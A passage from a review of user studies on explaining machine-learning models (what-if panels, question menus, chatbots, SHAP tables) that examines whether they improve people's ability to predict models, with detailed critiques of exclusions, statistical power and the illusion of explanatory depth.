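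The panel didn't improve decisions. In the two court tasks, no form of assistance significantly changed accuracy, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. In the profession task, people did better when they could see the model's predictions during the test, but people with the panel did no better than people with highlights. The panel also didn't make people more sceptical of the model's mistakes. In the release task, people who had the panel in both phases agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group, though not significantly more than people who had highlights in both phases.

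Whether a case was familiar affected people's agreement with the model more than the panel did. In the release task, people agreed with the model about ten points less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, and they were less likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In the profession task, the difference was small and in the opposite direction, perhaps because a very short biography gave people little to base their own judgment on.

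In both court tasks, people who had the panel during the test were more likely to call the assistance useful than those who had only highlights, even though the panel didn't make their decisions more accurate. In the profession task, there was no clear difference in how useful people found the assistance. Participants in the interactive groups typically took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

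One reason may be that many people hardly used the panel. In a pilot study with 15 students, Liu and colleagues saw some participants experiment with it at great length, while others used it only when prompted. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers added a video and a reminder before the main experiment.

### Which results are about predicting the model

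The two experiments measured different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. The admissions quiz tested how well people could predict what the model would do. Liu and colleagues asked people to predict what would happen in the world, so their accuracy figures show how often the person and model together reached the right decision.

Agreement doesn't measure how well people can predict the model, even though it compares their answers with the model's output, because they were trying to be right rather than to match the model. A participant might know that the model predicts a violation for anyone who has missed a court date, but think it is wrong about the defendant on the screen. Answering "will not violate" would lower this participant's agreement, even though they could have predicted the model perfectly. Someone who always copies the model's output would have perfect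 agreement but might not understand the model at all. The usefulness ratings measure neither prediction nor the quality of the decision.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of prediction separately. In this more recent experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of a model. Some of them also received ready-made counterfactuals, which gave either one altered version of the house or a range of values that would have changed the model's price by enough to matter. When people could see the model's price, those who received ranges estimated the true price more accurately than the control group, which received no explanations. Participants then estimated both the true price and the model's price for new houses, without being shown the model's price. No group did significantly better than the control group on either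 estimate.

Röber and colleagues describe the first result as better "model understanding", but people can improve their estimate of a price by making better use of a number on the screen, without understanding the model any better. Only the second test measures whether they could predict the model, and the explanations had no clear effect on it. Participants didn't choose what to change, so the experiment doesn't show whether a what-if panel would have done better.

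### What single changes miss

A what-if panel leaves people to choose which details to change, and they are likely to start with the features they already suspect matter. Wexler and colleagues report that some MIT students nearly missed a model's most important feature this way. The students had trained a linear model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions to search or frisk the people they stopped, and expected age, race and gender to matter. They hadn't planned to look closely at which officer made the stop, though they could have edited that field. But when they had the tool automatically find the most similar case with the opposite prediction, it often differed only in the officer, date and time. This drew their attention to the officer's identity, which turned out to matter more than anything else.

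Liu and colleagues suspect that their panel reinforced a similar habit. After the reoffending task, people who had used the panel were more likely than the others to list race and sex among the three features that most influenced their own predictions. In the release task, they were more likely to list age and the type of offence, and less likely to list prior convictions. These answers are suggestive, but they don't show what people changed in the panel. The interactive groups also saw a table of the model's weights, which could have drawn their attention to the same features. Listing race was not necessarily a mistake either, since it was among the three features most closely correlated with actual reoffending in the data.

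Even users who pick the right features can mispredict a model if they change only one feature at a time. For example, imagine two models that predict whether a defendant will violate the terms of release. Both output "will violate" when the score is above zero, and both give a score of −1.0 to a 40-year-old who has never missed a court date. Model A adds 0.6 if the defendant is under 25 and 0.6 if the defendant has missed a court date. Model B adds nothing for either alone and 1.2 for both together.

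| Age | Missed a court date | Score, model A | Score, model B | Prediction of both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | −1.0 | −1.0 | Will not violate |
| 22 | No | −0.4 | −1.0 | Will not violate |
| 40 | Yes | −0.4 | −1.0 | Will not violate |
| 22 | Yes | +0.2 | +0.2 | Will violate |

A user lowers a defendant's age from 40 to 22, sees no change in the prediction, and restores the original age. They then add a missed court date and again see no change. They conclude that neither feature matters, but the two changes together do alter the prediction, so the user will be wrong about every young defendant who has missed a court date.

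A panel that displays the score would help this user with model A, because each change moves the score by 0.6 and the two effects add up. It wouldn't help with model B, whose score stays at −1.0 until both features change. Model B has an *interaction*, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

The closed panel in the admissions experiment showed only one of four decisions, so an edit would often have had no visible effect. When Cheng and colleagues tested an early version, one person couldn't tell whether the panel had registered a change, so the researchers added a loading animation.

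Searching for interactions by hand quickly becomes tedious. The court tasks had seven features. Even if each had only two possible values, a person would have 7 single changes, 21 pairs of changes and 128 combinations to try. The admissions model's 15 attributes would give 105 pairs and 32,768 combinations.

People tend to make one change at a time. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people mock-ups of explanations for a model that identifies birds. Participants could edit six parts of the bird, such as the colour of a wing, with two options for each. In 61 of 72 trials, they made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. Someone who does this for all six parts sees 7 of the 64 possible pictures. Eleven participants struggled to work out cause and effect, and one said, "it's hard to reason about the combination of influences."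 Participants had only about two minutes per explanation, so it made sense to edit one part at a time.

Changing one feature at a time is also the right approach for a linear model. If the score is visible, one change per feature reveals every weight, and there are no interactions to find. Both Cheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used linear models, so the admissions result comes from the kind of model that best suits a what-if panel. Neither experiment could have caught people missing an interaction in the score, and neither reported which edits people made. People in the bird study showed the habit that leads to this mistake, but the study didn't test whether they then mispredicted the model. To measure how much this habit hurts people's predictions, researchers would have to give them a panel for a model with a known interaction and ask them to predict cases in which both interacting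 features change.

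## Asking questions about an income model and a bike-rental model

People who use a what-if panel must decide which changes to try. Software can help by listing questions about the model and computing the answers. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested whether people learn more by choosing questions from such a list than by reading all the answers in a report. The people who chose their questions predicted the model's outputs better. This is one of the strongest positive results for interactive probing. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) later let people ask a chatbot about another model and found no clear benefit.

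### A menu of seven questions

The first experiment used a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The model predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw one person's attributes at a time, such as age, occupation and investment outcome.

The interactive group clicked on questions and read the answers in a chat window. They could ask which attributes mattered most and least for a person's prediction, and how strongly each one influenced it. They could also ask which changes would reverse the prediction, and which attributes had to stay the same to preserve it. They could pick an attribute and ask how its values were distributed in the data, or what would happen to the prediction if only that attribute changed. For one person, the answer to that last question was that a major investment gain would switch the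 prediction to over $50,000.

The static group got all the answers at once, in a report that followed the order of the menu. Both groups therefore had access to the same information.

Participants chose questions from a fixed menu. Mindlin and colleagues decided against free text because their software would have had to process about 40,000 phrases for each new dataset. The menu guarantees that every question gets the right kind of answer. But people also learn from it which questions are worth asking, so the experiment can't show whether they would have thought of useful questions themselves.

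### Three phases and a score

Everyone went through the same three phases:

1. Participants judged whether each of ten people earned more than $50,000, using only what they already knew.
2. In each of ten learning rounds, they predicted the model's output for one person, saw the real output, and then asked questions or read the report. Next they predicted the output for an altered version of that person, with the changes highlighted. This is counterfactual simulation.
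3. They predicted the model's outputs for the ten people from the first phase, with no explanations to help them.

Participants' answers are scored against people's real incomes in the first phase and against the model's predictions in the last. A participant's gain between the two phases is therefore a poor measure of learning. The main result avoids this problem by comparing the two groups' final scores.

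Some of the ten people are harder to predict than others, so Mindlin and colleagues scored participants with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. The version they used estimates an ability *θ* for each participant and a difficulty *b* for each case, and assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

A participant with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of getting a case of difficulty 0 right, and a 27% chance with a case of difficulty 2.

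This adjustment shouldn't change who ranks above whom, so it should matter little here, because the researchers compared the groups by rank. In this version of the theory, when everyone answers the same cases, the estimated ability depends only on how many they got right. Someone who got seven easy cases right gets the same estimate as someone who got seven hard ones right. The adjustment did add some noise. In the preprint, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers repeated the scoring 100 times and got slightly different results each time, with an average *p*-value of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.003.

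### Better predictions without more confidence

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed 107 of them, 53 in the interactive group and 54 in the static group. The two groups did about equally well in the first phase, but the interactive group did better in the final phase. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the interactive group outscored one from the static group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would be a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations.

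The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.004, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by luck about four times in a thousand if the interface made no difference. That figure fits a one-sided test, which counts only differences in one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.007, which is still fairly strong evidence.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model or in how confident they were in their final predictions. Participants had just found out how many altered cases they had predicted correctly during the learning phase, and the groups did not differ significantly on those either. Similar feedback could have kept their confidence similar, so the result may not mean that people can learn more from asking questions without becoming overconfident.

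The lack of a clear difference during learning is harder to explain. If asking questions taught people more about the model, some of the benefit should have appeared when they predicted an altered case moments later. Perhaps the altered cases were easy for both groups, or the benefit built up too slowly to show in an average over all ten rounds. The final difference may also have been partly luck.

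### Nearly half the participants were left out

Mindlin and colleagues excluded 93 of their 200 participants. If researchers exclude people because of something that happened after random assignment, the groups may no longer be comparable.

The researchers kept people who finished the study, passed at least one attention check and did not finish extremely quickly. The speed cutoff can't have excluded many, since it applied only to times more than two standard deviations below the average. The researchers had added a made-up attribute called "Work Life Balance", which had no effect on the model, and they also excluded anyone who cited it as a reason for a prediction in the final phase.

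Mindlin and colleagues treated citing this attribute as a sign of inattention, but it is also a sign of not understanding the model. The two groups also had different chances to learn that the attribute was irrelevant. Every report listed it as the least important attribute, so people in the static group could read this ten times, while people in the interactive group saw it only if they asked the right question. Someone who never asked and then cited the attribute is an example of how interactive probing can fail, yet this person would not count against the interactive group's score.

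The similar final group sizes, 53 and 54, don't rule out bias from the exclusions. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) proved in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that excluding people can bias a result even when every group loses the same share, because different kinds of people may drop out of each group.

Suppose the menu has no effect. Each group has 100 people, of whom 60 predict seven of the final cases correctly and 40 predict five, so both groups average 6.2. The researchers exclude 30 people from the static group for reasons unrelated to their scores, and its average stays at 6.2. They also exclude 30 people from the interactive group, all of them low scorers who cited the irrelevant attribute. The remaining 70 average 6.7, so the menu appears to have helped.

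The bias could just as well go the other way. If the static group lost more of its weakest members, the menu's real benefit would be larger than reported. Aronow and colleagues found a case of this kind when they repeated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons with 2,733 people. Excluding those who failed a check on what they had read made the original study's conclusion look weaker.

Exclusions like these are common even in good journals. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, examined 75 articles reporting experiments from three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, the researchers had excluded people or adjusted the analysis based on something the experiment itself could have affected.

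Researchers can avoid the problem by checking attention before people see the menu or the report, so that neither can affect who passes. They can also report the result for everyone who finished, whether or not they passed. Nakamura and Imai (2026) offer a third option in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*. Their method estimates the effect among attentive people without assuming that any single check is accurate, but it requires at least three checks whose errors are unrelated. In one experiment they reanalysed, people answered three questions about tips for spotting false news. About 82% passed each question, but only 66% passed all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had absorbed the tips, so requiring people to pass every check can exclude some who were paying attention.

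Mindlin and colleagues put their data online. If the files include the people they excluded, anyone could check whether the benefit remains when those people are counted.

### The final cases resembled the ones people had studied

Participants had already seen the ten final cases in the first phase, but without the model's outputs. In between, they studied similar cases. The researchers made these learning cases by changing one to three attributes of the original ten people, then changed the learning cases again to make the altered versions. A participant might therefore answer correctly by remembering that the model predicted a high income for someone very similar, without having any general idea of how the model works.

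The researchers kept the cases similar because of a trial run with 80 computer science students. In that trial, they tested the students during the learning phase on randomly selected cases, which differed so much from the cases with explanations that the students struggled to apply what they had learned. The trial also used a medical dataset with numerical features, and the students found its thresholds hard to memorise. The main experiment used familiar and mostly non-numerical attributes instead.

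These changes made learning easier to detect, but they also limit what an overseer can conclude from the result. The interactive group got better at predicting a model that had familiar inputs, and they were tested on cases close to those they had asked about. The trial run suggests the benefit might shrink on cases that look quite different.

### What the best and worst learners asked

Mindlin and colleagues also compared the questions of the 15 best and 15 worst performers in the interactive group. The best performers asked more questions before moving on to the next case. They typically began with the most important attributes and then asked what would happen if a particular attribute changed. The worst performers more often started with individual attributes.

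The comparison was exploratory and the two versions of the paper don't quite agree, so it may not support advising people to find out what matters and then test it. The preprint selected the 15 best and worst participants by how much they improved, while the published version used their final scores. The published version also calls them the top and bottom 15%, although 15% of 53 is only eight. It reports a correlation of 0.51 between final scores and questions about individual attributes, whereas the preprint found no significant correlation between final scores and the questions people asked.

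Even a reliable pattern would not show that the questions caused the learning, because careful people probably ask more questions and also pay more attention to the answers. To test the advice, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different orders of questions. People's own ratings are no guide, since the best and worst performers both rated the question about changing one attribute least useful, even though the best performers used it especially often.

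In the preprint, the static group's first and final scores correlated at 0.43. The preprint also reports that people in this group often kept their original predictions after the learning phase. They may have skimmed the long report and fallen back on their own ideas about who earns a lot, which could explain why the report worked less well. In that case, a shorter report might have worked as well as a menu. Mindlin and colleagues did not include a group that read only the answers another participant had chosen, so the benefit could come from choosing the questions or just from having less to read.

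### A chatbot for a flawed model

Kruschel and colleagues replaced the menu with an assistant, an OpenAI language model that people could question in their own words. The assistant had access to the prediction model that people were learning about, which used the weather, the time, the type of day and the season to estimate how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. The prediction model added up a separate contribution from each feature, and on-screen plots showed how much each value raised or lowered the estimate.

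The researchers deliberately made the model worse by training it on only a random part of the data. This raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and made some of its predictions implausible, such as more rentals in strong wind. They wanted to see whether the assistant would help people notice such faults.

The 42 participants made decisions in their jobs, in areas such as marketing or operations. Everyone could see the model's predictions and the plots. One group could also question the assistant, while the other could read questions and answers on how to interpret the plots. Participants estimated rentals for 16 practice cases and saw the true number after each. The model was accurate on half of these cases and far off on the other half. Participants then estimated rentals for similar new cases, without feedback, the assistant or the written answers.

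Finally, they took two quizzes of eight questions each. The first tested *model understanding*, with questions about how the model worked and how it treated particular values of a feature. The second tested *error identification*, with questions about the range of values in which the model was badly wrong. The correct answers were the ranges where the model differed most from a version trained on all the data.

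The table shows the results. The intervals are approximate, because they come from the paper's *t*-tests and rounded averages.

| Measure | Assistant | Written answers | For comparison | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding, share correct | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 (guessing) | +0.03 (−0.09 to +0.15) |
| Error identification, share correct | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.17 (guessing) | +0.03 (−0.07 to +0.13) |
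| Average error in estimating rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model) | +2.9 (−9.7 to +15.5) |

Both groups did much better than guessing in the quizzes, and their estimates were closer to the truth than the model's. The assistant made no significant difference to any of the three measures. People who could use it scored slightly higher in the quizzes but made slightly larger errors in their estimates.

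### What 42 people can show

Kruschel and colleagues write that, because the observed effect was small, they would not expect the result to change substantially "even with a much larger participant sample". Their data can't support this. With so few people, the experiment had low *power*, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that really exists.

Suppose that 21 people were in each group. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

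√(2/21) ≈ 0.31

For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach significance plus 0.84 to allow for chance variation. That equals 0.87 standard deviations, or about 0.9 with a correction for small samples. An effect this large would be remarkable for a chatbot added to a screen that already explains the model. If the assistant helped by 0.55 standard deviations, as the question menu seems to have done, an experiment with 42 people would miss the effect about 60% of the time.

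The observed difference in model understanding was about 0.15 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the assistant could have moderately harmed understanding or greatly improved it. The interval also includes the 0.55 from the income experiment, so the two results are consistent even though only the income result is statistically significant.

A small study is a poor guide to what a larger one will find. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) illustrates this with studies that compared the vocabularies of older and younger adults. The large studies show that older adults know more words, but the results of studies with about 20 people ranged from 1.5 standard deviations in favour of the young to 2.5 in favour of the old. Someone who had seen only one of the small studies could easily have concluded that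 younger adults know more words.

Brysbaert also notes that when a small study finds a significant effect, it tends to overestimate its size, which is a reason to be careful with the income experiment too. With groups of 53 and 54 people, a difference had to reach nearly 0.4 standard deviations to count as significant. If the menu's true benefit is smaller than that, any significant estimate of it would have been too large.

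Failing to find a difference does not show that an assistant makes no practical difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends first deciding how small a difference would be too small to matter, then testing whether the data rule out anything larger. If that limit is half a standard deviation, the 90% interval around the difference must lie entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. For model understanding, it runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the result is inconclusive.

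About 64 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a true difference of 0.15 standard deviations would take about 700 per group, and few people would care about a benefit that small. Kruschel and colleagues may be right that the assistant adds little, but they call their results preliminary and the question open.

### Why a menu might help when a chatbot does not

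Even if larger studies confirmed both results, the difference could have several explanations. One is that the control group in the bike-rental experiment had much more help. It could see plots of how each feature affected the prediction and written answers to questions people had often asked in an earlier trial, so the assistant had little left to explain. The static group in the income experiment had to find what it needed in a long report, one person at a time.

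The interactive group in the income experiment also had to use the menu, because clicking on questions was the only way to see an explanation, whereas participants in the bike-rental experiment could ignore the assistant and look at the plots. Kruschel and colleagues describe participants' use of the assistant as modest but don't say how many questions participants asked. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of having an assistant available, which may be much smaller than the effect of using one. They plan to study people's conversation records in a larger experiment.

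The tests differed as well. The income experiment measured simulation accuracy directly, with ten cases and two possible outputs for each. The closest equivalent in the bike-rental experiment is the quiz on model understanding, which covered the model's behaviour in general. The quiz was arguably harder, because people couldn't answer by remembering a similar case. The rental estimates don't measure simulation accuracy, since people were trying to match the true number of rentals.

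People improved on the model's estimates by about 21 rentals on average, but this doesn't show that they understood its faults. The test cases resembled the practice set, in which the model was far off half the time, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Someone who doubts that people cycle more in strong wind could lower the model's estimate without studying the model. Every participant also received feedback on the practice cases, which probably helped. On the second quiz's questions about where the model went wrong, people chose the correct range only a third of the time.

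## Feeling of understanding and tested understanding

Most people who try out a model probably stop once they feel they understand it, but that feeling can be wrong. People with the *illusion of explanatory depth* believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do, typically until someone asks them for the details. Psychologists first measured this illusion with everyday objects such as zips and can openers. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, later looked for it in people learning about a loan model. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, suspected it of causing *overreliance*, which means following a system's output when it is wrong.

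### Rate, explain, rate again

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) taught people to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and had them rate how well they understood 48 things. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the result.

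Since both numbers are ratings, a fall shows that people no longer stand by their first answer, but not how much they know. It may not even reflect a gap in their understanding of the topic they explained. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them and rated all six again. In the second experiment, ratings fell by 0.36 points for the device people had explained and by 0.44 for the five they hadn't. Ratings also fell by 0.19 among people who described a bedroom instead of explaining a device.

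About half of the fall therefore seems to come from rating the same thing twice, although earlier studies with comparison groups usually found no such effect. For the explained device, the extra fall was only just significant on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.046) and would not have been significant on a two-sided one. The evidence is much stronger that trying to explain one thing, such as a zip, makes people less confident that they understand others, such as helicopters.

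People may also interpret the question differently the second time they answer it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it. Their first rating may be about using the speaker, and their second about its mechanism. Meyers and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling people to rate how well they could describe each step and its cause. Ratings still fell, so the change in interpretation explains at most part of the drop. An overseer who claims to understand a loan model may likewise only mean that they know how to operate it.

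Earlier work by Gaviria and Corredor suggested that people overrate their understanding most on topics where knowledge is socially desirable. An AI system is presumably such a topic for the person overseeing it. However, Gaviria and Corredor's 2024 experiment with 255 students found no direct effect of social desirability.

### A spreadsheet of loan requests

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to a model. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform, where a random forest used seven features to estimate each borrower's risk of missing a payment. A spreadsheet-like table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with cells coloured by their SHAP values. Red marked details that pushed the risk above the average of 32%, and blue marked those that pushed it below. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the estimated risk by seven percentage points. Participants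 could also load another 16 requests or enter a borrower of their own and see the prediction, so they could probe the model as well as read about it.

Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. Everyone explored the table for up to ten minutes, then wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model worked. Next, they answered eight questions about its predictions, then saw their answers next to the model's. They rated their understanding after each step. The crowd workers had an extra first step, in which they studied predictions without explanations.

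On the scale, 1 meant being able to name the features, 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and 7 meant knowing how much particular values mattered and how features interacted. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rating taken after | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
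| Answering prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Twenty-five of the 40 moderated participants and 77 of the 107 crowd workers lowered their rating between exploring the explanations and seeing their results. The crowd workers stayed confident while they wrote their explanations and answered the questions, and lost confidence only when they saw their results. They had explored the table for less than four minutes on average, compared with almost ten for the moderated group, which may be why writing an explanation didn't lower their confidence.

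Chromik and colleagues had no comparison group that only repeated the ratings. But the crowd workers' ratings barely moved the first two times they repeated them, so repetition is unlikely to explain the one-point drop at the end. A simpler explanation is that people rate themselves lower after a bad mark, which is sensible and suggests that they had expected to do better.

Both groups did score poorly, with the moderated group getting 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. But the scoring was strict. Six questions asked for the predicted risk in bands of 20 percentage points, so a person who chose 41–60% when the model predicted 68% got no credit. Answers were off by 1.1 to 1.2 bands on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so people had learned something. A person who gives a rating of 4.75 is claiming little more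 than to know which features matter most, and could be right about that and still choose the wrong band.

The explanations made people feel that they understood more. Crowd workers' average rating rose from 4.33 to 4.75 when they saw the SHAP values, and 53 of them raised their rating by at least a point. Nobody answered prediction questions before seeing the explanations, so there is no way to tell whether their predictions also improved.

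### From single loans to a general picture

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud. They scanned the colours for patterns, and one wanted "global heuristics that always apply". Another sorted the table, loaded new requests several times and soon decided that the prediction followed credit history regardless of anything else. After a few more samples, this participant found a case that broke the rule.

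Exceptions like this guided most of the six. They often copied an odd case into the row for made-up borrowers and changed one value at a time, or compared two similar applicants. All of them realised features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. To remember a surprising case, they turned it into a rule about one or two features, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another feature, such as gender, had contributed. Some assumed more dependants must always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they did not.

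SHAP values make such mistakes easy. Suppose a model adds 30 points of risk only if an applicant is both self-employed and living in a rural area, and compare this applicant with one who is neither. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the different orders in which the features could be added. Self-employment adds nothing if it comes first and 30 points if it comes second, so its value is

(0 + 30) / 2 = 15

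The rural address also gets 15 points. A user who sees the two red cells will naturally expect the model to add 15 points for a self-employed person in a city, but it adds none. Both values are correct for the applicant on the screen, and the mistake is applying one of them to a different applicant.

### Loan decisions with a dashboard or an assistant

He and colleagues took applications from the same public set of loan records. Their participants judged whether each of ten applicants was creditworthy, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. The researchers chose the ten so that the model judged seven of them correctly. In a trial run, 20 people without the model had been right about 60% of the time.

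The control group saw only the recommendation. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation on separate tabs, including SHAP values and a what-if panel. A third group got the same explanations from a scripted assistant, by clicking buttons in a chat window. A fourth group had a scripted assistant that drew attention to the three features each person had named as most important to their own decision. The last group could type questions to an assistant running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

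The analysis covers 306 people, with 61 or 62 in each group. He and colleagues recruited the GPT-4 group later, outside their preregistered plan, so comparisons with it are less secure. They also excluded 107 of the 352 people recruited for the other four groups, for failing an attention check or having missing data. As in the income experiment, these exclusions could have made the groups less comparable.

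Three of the four measures of understanding were single-statement ratings. People rated how far they agreed that the explanations had helped them understand the influential features, that they could see why the system gave particular explanations, and that their understanding had improved over the tasks. The fourth was a test that compared the three features people said had most influenced their own decision with the model's SHAP ranking. Someone who knew exactly which features drove the model but disagreed with it would therefore score badly. Nobody had to predict the model's output, so the study did not measure simulation accuracy.

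The dashboard and the two scripted assistants produced no significant differences in any of the ratings. The paper's abstract reports better understanding with the conversational interface, but the results section reports no support for that hypothesis. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on the test than the other three groups that received explanations.

A questionnaire measured trust on three scales. People with the dashboard or a scripted assistant rated the system as more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but the dashboard and assistant groups did not differ significantly from each other. The interfaces had no significant effect on how competent people thought the system was or on their overall trust in it.

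Reliance was a matter of behaviour, and here the differences were large. He and colleagues report how often people agreed with the model and how often their final decision was correct. From these two figures, we can work out how often people agreed with right and wrong recommendations. Let *a* be the share of right recommendations that people agreed with and *b* the share of wrong ones. With seven right and three wrong recommendations,

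10 × agreement = 7*a* + 3*b*

10 × accuracy = 7*a* + 3(1 − *b*)

Solving these equations gives the third and fourth columns of figures in the table, and rounding could shift those figures by a point or two. The fifth column is the paper's own measure of how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the model was wrong.

| Group | Final decisions correct (%) | Agreed with the model (%) | Agreed when it was right (%) | Agreed when it was wrong (%) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice (%) | Minutes spent |
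|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62 | 74 | 76 | 70 | 57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65 | 86 | 86 | 85 | 29 | 34 |
| Scripted assistant | 67 | 89 | 90 | 87 | 23 | 52 |
| Scripted assistant, own features | 64 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 26 | 45 |
| GPT-4 assistant | 63 | 89 | 87 | 93 | 11 | 62 |

The explanations made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. The resulting gains and losses in accuracy largely cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the GPT-4 assistant gave up right answers most often, and significantly more often than people with the dashboard. The paper reports no significant difference between them and people with scripted assistants, so the evidence that a language model makes overreliance worse is limited. Each person also saw only three wrong recommendations, so individual scores are very rough.

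### Whether an illusion caused the overreliance

He and colleagues infer that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, which led them to trust the model too much. They did not measure the illusion directly, either by having people rate their understanding before and after explaining the model, as Chromik and colleagues did, or by comparing people's ratings with their scores for predicting the model.

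The supporting evidence is correlational. People who said the explanations had helped them understand the features were less likely to keep a right answer when given wrong advice (a correlation of −0.29). A general tendency to trust machines could explain part of this, since it was associated with both higher ratings and more overreliance, but adjusting for it would weaken the correlation only to about −0.25.

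A bigger problem for the inference is that people who did better on the *test* were just as likely to give up a right answer (−0.30). If a false sense of understanding caused the overreliance, people who really understood more should have overrelied less. The test may explain this result, because anyone who adopts the model's reasons will score well on it and will probably adopt the model's recommendation too. But in that case, the study has no good measure of real understanding to compare with the ratings.

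Participants also had a good reason to follow the model, which was right 70% of the time, more often than any group of participants. They earned a bonus of five pence for each correct decision, so copying every recommendation would have paid 35 pence, compared with about 30 for someone working alone. But this incentive alone doesn't explain why people with the dashboard or assistants followed the model more than the control group, which got equally good recommendations. The dashboard and assistants would also have to have made the model's advantage more apparent, and people who used them did not rate its competence significantly higher.

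Some people may have agreed with the model to get through the last few applications quickly. He and colleagues expected the session to last half an hour and paid £4 for it, but the GPT-4 group took over an hour on average, perhaps partly because they had to wait for replies. However, the dashboard group took only 34 minutes and still agreed with 85% of the wrong recommendations.

Fluent wording could have added to the effect of the GPT-4 assistant. Some participants asked it whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy, and an answer that restated the model's recommendation could have sounded like a second opinion. This group also saw a different mix of explanations, opening the plots of a feature's general effect about four times each, compared with about 14 times for people with the scripted assistants. That may be why they did worse on the test. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*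 offers an explanation closer to He and colleagues' own, that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. None of this explains why the dashboard, which involved no conversation, had much the same effect as the scripted assistants.

The illusion of understanding is a plausible cause of overreliance, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the other possible causes. A better test would give all participants the same explanations, then have a random half predict the model's outputs and see their scores. If the illusion causes overreliance, that half should lower their ratings of their own understanding and then follow fewer wrong recommendations.

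### What a fall in confidence tells an overseer

Interacting with a model does not always inflate people's confidence. In the income experiment, choosing questions improved people's predictions without significantly raising their ratings of their own understanding. In the admissions experiment, the what-if panel improved predictions and raised those ratings. But people who design a chatbot can come to trust it more without getting better at predicting its behavior.

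But the income result doesn't make the ratings trustworthy. If two groups feel they understand a model equally well but one predicts it better, their ratings don't reflect a real difference in skill. An overseer who relied on the ratings would not know which group to put in charge.

For the same reason, overseers shouldn't be much reassured when their confidence survives a test without feedback. Chromik and colleagues' crowd workers got two thirds of the questions wrong and were as confident after the test as before it. They needed to see the model's actual outputs to learn that they were wrong. An overseer can check their own understanding by writing down predictions for new inputs, with a confidence level for each, and then running the model on those inputs.

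Eight predictions are too few, however. A person who can predict 60% of a model's outputs on average will get three or fewer out of eight right about 17% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that they have learned nothing. With a hundred predictions, the standard error is about five percentage points. For a yes-or-no output, that is enough to tell whether a person's mental model is useful or poor, provided the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use.

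An overseer can't tell from a fall in confidence which part of their mental model is wrong. Meyers and colleagues' participants became less sure about devices they hadn't tried to explain. Similarly, an overseer who does badly at predicting a model's decisions on loans to the self-employed may start to doubt things they had right about the model. The individual errors are more useful because they show which kinds of input to probe next.

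In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85% of participants with a moderator and 69% of the crowd workers agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding, but this is also a self-rating. One participant who thought aloud expected to understand the model much better after a second attempt. The experiment ended after one round, so nobody knows whether the people who lost confidence went on to predict the model better.

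## Guessing from one chatbot answer to the next

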